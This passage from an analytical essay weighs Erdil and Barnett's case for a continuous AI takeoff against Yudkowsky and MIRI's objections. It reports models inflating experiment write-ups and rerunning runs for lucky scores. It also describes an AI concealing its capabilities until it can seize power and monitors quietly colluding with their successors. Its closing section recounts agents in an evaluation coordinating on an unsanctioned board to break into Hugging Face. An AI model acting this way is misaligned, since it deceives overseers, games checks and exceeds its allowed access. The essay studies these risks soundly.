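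This doesn't refute their argument about bottlenecks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more productive researchers must have become for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Because progress also comes from greater training compute, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments are equally important and σ is 1, this takes four to nine times as much research labour. Cotra raised her estimate to about ten times because researchers had already found many of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times.

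With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, a two- to threefold speed-up would take about 5 to 26 times as much labour and would still be below the fivefold ceiling. A much larger speed-up without more computing power for experiments would be evidence against a ceiling that low. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Erdil and Barnett's narrower prediction is that AI will automate much ordinary work before it *fully* takes over research, and this is still unresolved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) explains that AI agents write code and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

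Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answered "not yet". They gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it. The study tested only one task, and Owen and Bye stressed that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

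*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar test with two agents. Each had to answer the main question of an unpublished conference paper. The paper's authors reviewed both attempts and, according to Research & Development World, rejected them with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers could compare them with their own work.

AI hasn't taken over ordinary office work either. Epoch tried six models on 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and Mantell and Stewart again reported "not yet". So far, AI has greatly sped up one kind of research without fully automating it, and this has happened before any large wave of job losses. Erdil and Barnett barely allowed for this intermediate stage in their argument, because they focused on what AI would need to replace researchers completely.

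### Stronger models inside the laboratories

Their case for wide deployment also assumes that companies will sell what they build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one includes its unreleased models. The public models alone could suggest a single step up and otherwise no change of pace. The OpenAI model that disproved the Poincaré conjecture was also internal.

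Outsiders can therefore learn about important progress late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Unreleased models are compatible with Barnett's 2019 definition of a continuous takeoff, but they weaken the prediction that most people will see AI's effects before the most powerful systems exist. Competition for funding may prevent one company from getting far ahead, but it doesn't force companies to release their best models as soon as they work. GATE doesn't model this choice because it has a single planner instead of competing firms.

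Companies have a strong reason to sell AI because they need the money for chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing power and data. But they note that the loop can operate within a single firm without much effect on the wider economy. A company might sell enough AI to pay for its next model while most of the world's work went on as before.

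## Where they disagree with Yudkowsky and MIRI

Eliezer Yudkowsky also expects most of the world's work to go on much as before while AI improves, but he thinks this will end abruptly, when an AI kills everyone. He explained why in September 2021, first in comments on Paul Christiano's case for slow takeoff and then in a debate with him. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November. Much of Yudkowsky's argument applies to Barnett too, because Barnett had already named Christiano as a leading defender of the continuous view.

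### Smooth progress and sudden effects

Yudkowsky accepts that the most dangerous AI will have predecessors, and that someone will be able to find, in hindsight, a measure on which progress was smooth. But he denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

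*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal. It transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although its rate of progress hasn't changed.

Barnett joined this dispute with a comment pointing out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern replied that such a score can't be used to tell when a model will become useful. Yudkowsky added that gradualists were pointing to smooth trends in one thing and then promising smoothness in another. Christiano offered to predict jobs or revenue instead. GATE has the weakness that Gwern and Yudkowsky described, since it has to assume how computing power turns into automated tasks.

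Self-improvement could make the change even sharper. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size over 10,000 generations, but if the average is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold.

Christiano replied that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. It might first double the speed of the whole field, then double it again six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last only a month, or even an hour. Scott Alexander found such a short stage hard to believe. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for the rest, so he expected AI to go through a similar stage.

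The record up to late 2026 looks more like Christiano's version. At Anthropic, METR found that AI speeds up AI research considerably but hasn't led to runaway progress. A threshold could still lie ahead.

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to a species that could build spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find any easy improvement early. Yudkowsky granted that this would change the shape of the progress curve, but he still thought the human case showed that a small change in design can make progress possible in many fields at once. Alexander came away thinking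 the comparison deserved little weight.

Barnett and Christiano also expected heavy investment to close the gaps between competitors. Yudkowsky replied that investors often don't know which path will work, so one group might spend $1 billion on the right one before anyone else had spent $100 million. The close race among the leading AI companies in 2026 fits Barnett's view better. But in 2021 Yudkowsky had allowed for a crowded race, and he thought everyone would die in that case too.

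### Why the economy might give no warning

Yudkowsky makes a separate argument about the economy, which could hold even if capabilities rose smoothly. He argues that governments and large organisations are slow to allow new things. He noted in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the delay came from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. He thought the world might end before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car, even if the technology existed by then. In his view, economic output stays on its usual path until an AI is powerful enough to act without anyone's permission.

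An AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose it wants to seize power and expects people to switch it off if they notice. While it can conceal only 95% of what it is doing, its best choice is to do nothing suspicious. Once a slight increase in its abilities lets it conceal everything, its behaviour changes completely and it tries to seize power.

If Yudkowsky is right about this, Erdil and Barnett are wrong to expect widespread and obvious automation before the most powerful systems exist. Barnett's 2019 claim was only about capability, so it could still be true, and years of ordinary growth wouldn't show that capability was about to jump.

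In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, went through the US economy sector by sector and found plenty of room for automation. The law allows robotic factories, and manufacturers can build them wherever governments are friendliest. Software is worth nearly half a trillion dollars a year, and almost no rules govern how companies write it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed person could relay an AI's advice. Shulman thought that large numbers of very capable chatbots could more than double GDP.

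To Yudkowsky, this seemed to include only the favorable factors. He said companies and governments were already failing to do many things that existing technology allowed, such as setting aside new cities for robotic cars. He also doubted that automating one part of a business would achieve much, since Amazon can't ship ten times as many goods just because its warehouse costs fall tenfold. Shulman answered that past growth figures already reflect a normal amount of stupidity, and that AI would be powerful enough to have large effects despite it.

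Adoption was still low in late 2026, as Yudkowsky expected, but regulation may not be the main reason. Few laws prevent a company from using AI to lay out a newsletter, but the agent Epoch tried wasn't reliable enough to do it. If unreliability is the main obstacle, adoption could speed up as the systems improve, which is what Erdil and Barnett expect.

### Predictions about the years before

Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky kept describing events as surprises for gradualists without saying in advance what he expected. When they discussed Codex, an early OpenAI system for writing code, Christiano guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

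Christiano's guess could at least turn out to be wrong. The growth rate he guessed was probably too low, since the total revenue of leading AI companies has grown much faster, although that revenue covers much more than coding.

Barnett made a similar complaint in 2024, in reply to an announcement about MIRI's communications strategy. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century below 20%, while several people at MIRI seemed to put it above 80% unless the world stopped AI development. Barnett argued that a theory good enough to justify such confidence should yield new predictions about the years before the catastrophe. He thought MIRI rarely made such predictions, and that this made its theory look unfalsifiable.

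Yudkowsky answers this kind of charge by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Commenters offered examples. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. A person who can't predict a single move by the chess program Stockfish can still be sure of losing to it.

Barnett agreed that an endpoint can sometimes be predicted when the path to it can't. But he said that physics and chemistry offer strong evidence for the endpoint in such cases, and he had seen nothing comparable for the claim that AI leads to human extinction almost regardless of how people develop it. The chess example also assumes a two-sided contest in which the AI has the goal of winning and people can win only if it loses. Another commenter noted that knowing an endpoint usually tells you something about the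 path. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where to look for it next month.

Yudkowsky's view does imply a few things about what happens before a catastrophe. Christiano thought that world output would very likely grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve and said that, if AI clearly caused it, events would look much more like Christiano's scenario. He also agreed with Shulman that a single discovery that suddenly and greatly improved automated programming or competition mathematics would be much more likely if Yudkowsky's view was right. He didn't expect such a discovery within the next three years, but thought the chance would rise as catastrophe approached.

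His theory is therefore falsifiable in principle, but much of the evidence that would confirm it would come very late. One of Barnett's critics replied that the same is true of more hopeful theories. If two theories predict the same events until it is nearly too late, neither is more testable than the other. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes that MIRI must be wrong, but only the theoretical arguments themselves could justify confidence above 80%.

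### One try or many

In November 2025, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on Mechanize's website, extending the criticism to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They began the essay by noting that critics accused them of endangering the world through their work.

The book compares AI training to evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but nobody could easily have predicted that they would love ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares think training will likewise give AI strange preferences, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

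Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which hold far less information than the brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They compare this training to raising a child in a society where everyone condemns lending at interest. The child will almost certainly grow up to condemn it too. One critic answers that precise adjustments don't solve the problem if many sets of values would produce the same good behaviour in training.

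The essay's argument about gradual progress concerns the book's claim that humanity gets only "one try". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their safety methods only on AI too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods then have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do so.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, where they can resist control in some situations but people can still correct them. They also imagine genetic engineers making people a little more intelligent in each generation. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have had many chances to notice problems along the way.

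They add that this process is already working, and credit repeated releases and repairs, rather than any single solution, with making OpenAI's models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued by analogy that a slow takeoff wouldn't help, because hostile dragons will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answered that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

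Critics on LessWrong replied that even if progress is gradual and people practise on weak systems, some AI will be the first able to take over, and none of its predecessors will have shown what they would do with that option. S.K., who posted a line-by-line critique of the essay, argued that today's AI has nothing to gain from destroying humanity because it can't yet survive without people. Advanced models may also recognise when someone is testing them, in which case millions of harmless conversations would reveal little about a stronger model.

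S.K. also described AI 2027, a scenario in which developers fail to notice that a model has developed the wrong goals because they can't read its reasoning. They discover the problem only in its more dangerous successor. The scenario shows how repeated testing could fail, but it is fiction, and Barnett and colleagues had criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on stories.

Yudkowsky and MIRI are right that there will be a first system able to take over, but the Epoch researchers are right that in a gradual takeoff it will be only slightly more capable than the one before. Tests of earlier systems are good practice if an AI's obedience doesn't depend on its chances of winning a fight, but trends in capability can't show whether it does. If it does, a small increase in ability could cause a large change in behaviour that the earlier tests would miss.

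### Whether a continuous takeoff would be safer

In his 2019 post, Barnett described two ways to deal with an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals until it is strong enough to rebel. Developers could try to make sure that no system ever deceives them, or they could shut down deceptive systems as they found them. If capability jumped suddenly, only the first would help. He thought the second was promising in a continuous takeoff, because each new AI would be only slightly better than the older ones monitoring it. A failure might then resemble a bad product launch, like Windows Vista's, rather than a sudden conquest of the world.

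Commenters objected that a hostile AI too weak to win alone has no reason to rebel. It could behave well, help monitor its successors and quietly influence them to share its goals. If the usual training methods regularly produced such systems, most monitors would eventually be untrustworthy too.

Competition could make this worse. A company that deploys one more profitable but untrustworthy AI earns all the revenue from it and raises the world's total risk only slightly, so every company has a reason to do it. Together, these AIs might at some point become too strong to control, even if capabilities rise smoothly throughout and no single system becomes stronger than everyone else.

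Barnett answered that failed rebellions would come before the first successful one, and that developers would learn from them. If an AI could hide its intentions indefinitely, he would already count that as a successful rebellion. He added that he wasn't recommending this approach as a standard for safety.

His answer is strongest if there are many different systems, because only one has to act too early. If 300 hostile systems each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, there would be a 95% chance of at least one warning. But copies of the same model aren't independent, and they might all wait.

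A warning also helps only if developers can act on it. One commenter doubted that seeing a failure would make any of the known problems easy to solve. Developers might keep correcting an AI's goals while it kept finding the next loophole. Others were more hopeful. They suggested that using a reliable test for hidden goals during training would let developers return to the point where something went wrong, though nobody in the discussion claimed to have such a test.

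Barnett thought a gradual takeoff would still be dangerous. In 2024, he wrote that the main risks would come long after people had gradually handed control to AI. He compared this to handing control to one's children. He expected a global pause to achieve little because he doubted that anyone could solve such distant problems in advance.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. Barnett could call this an early failure by systems far too weak to take over the world, and his 2025 essay listed this kind of gaming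 among the most plausible risks. Yudkowsky could reply that years of repairs hadn't stopped hundreds of agents from working together against their developer's rules, and that an AI waiting for a better chance wouldn't have joined the attack.
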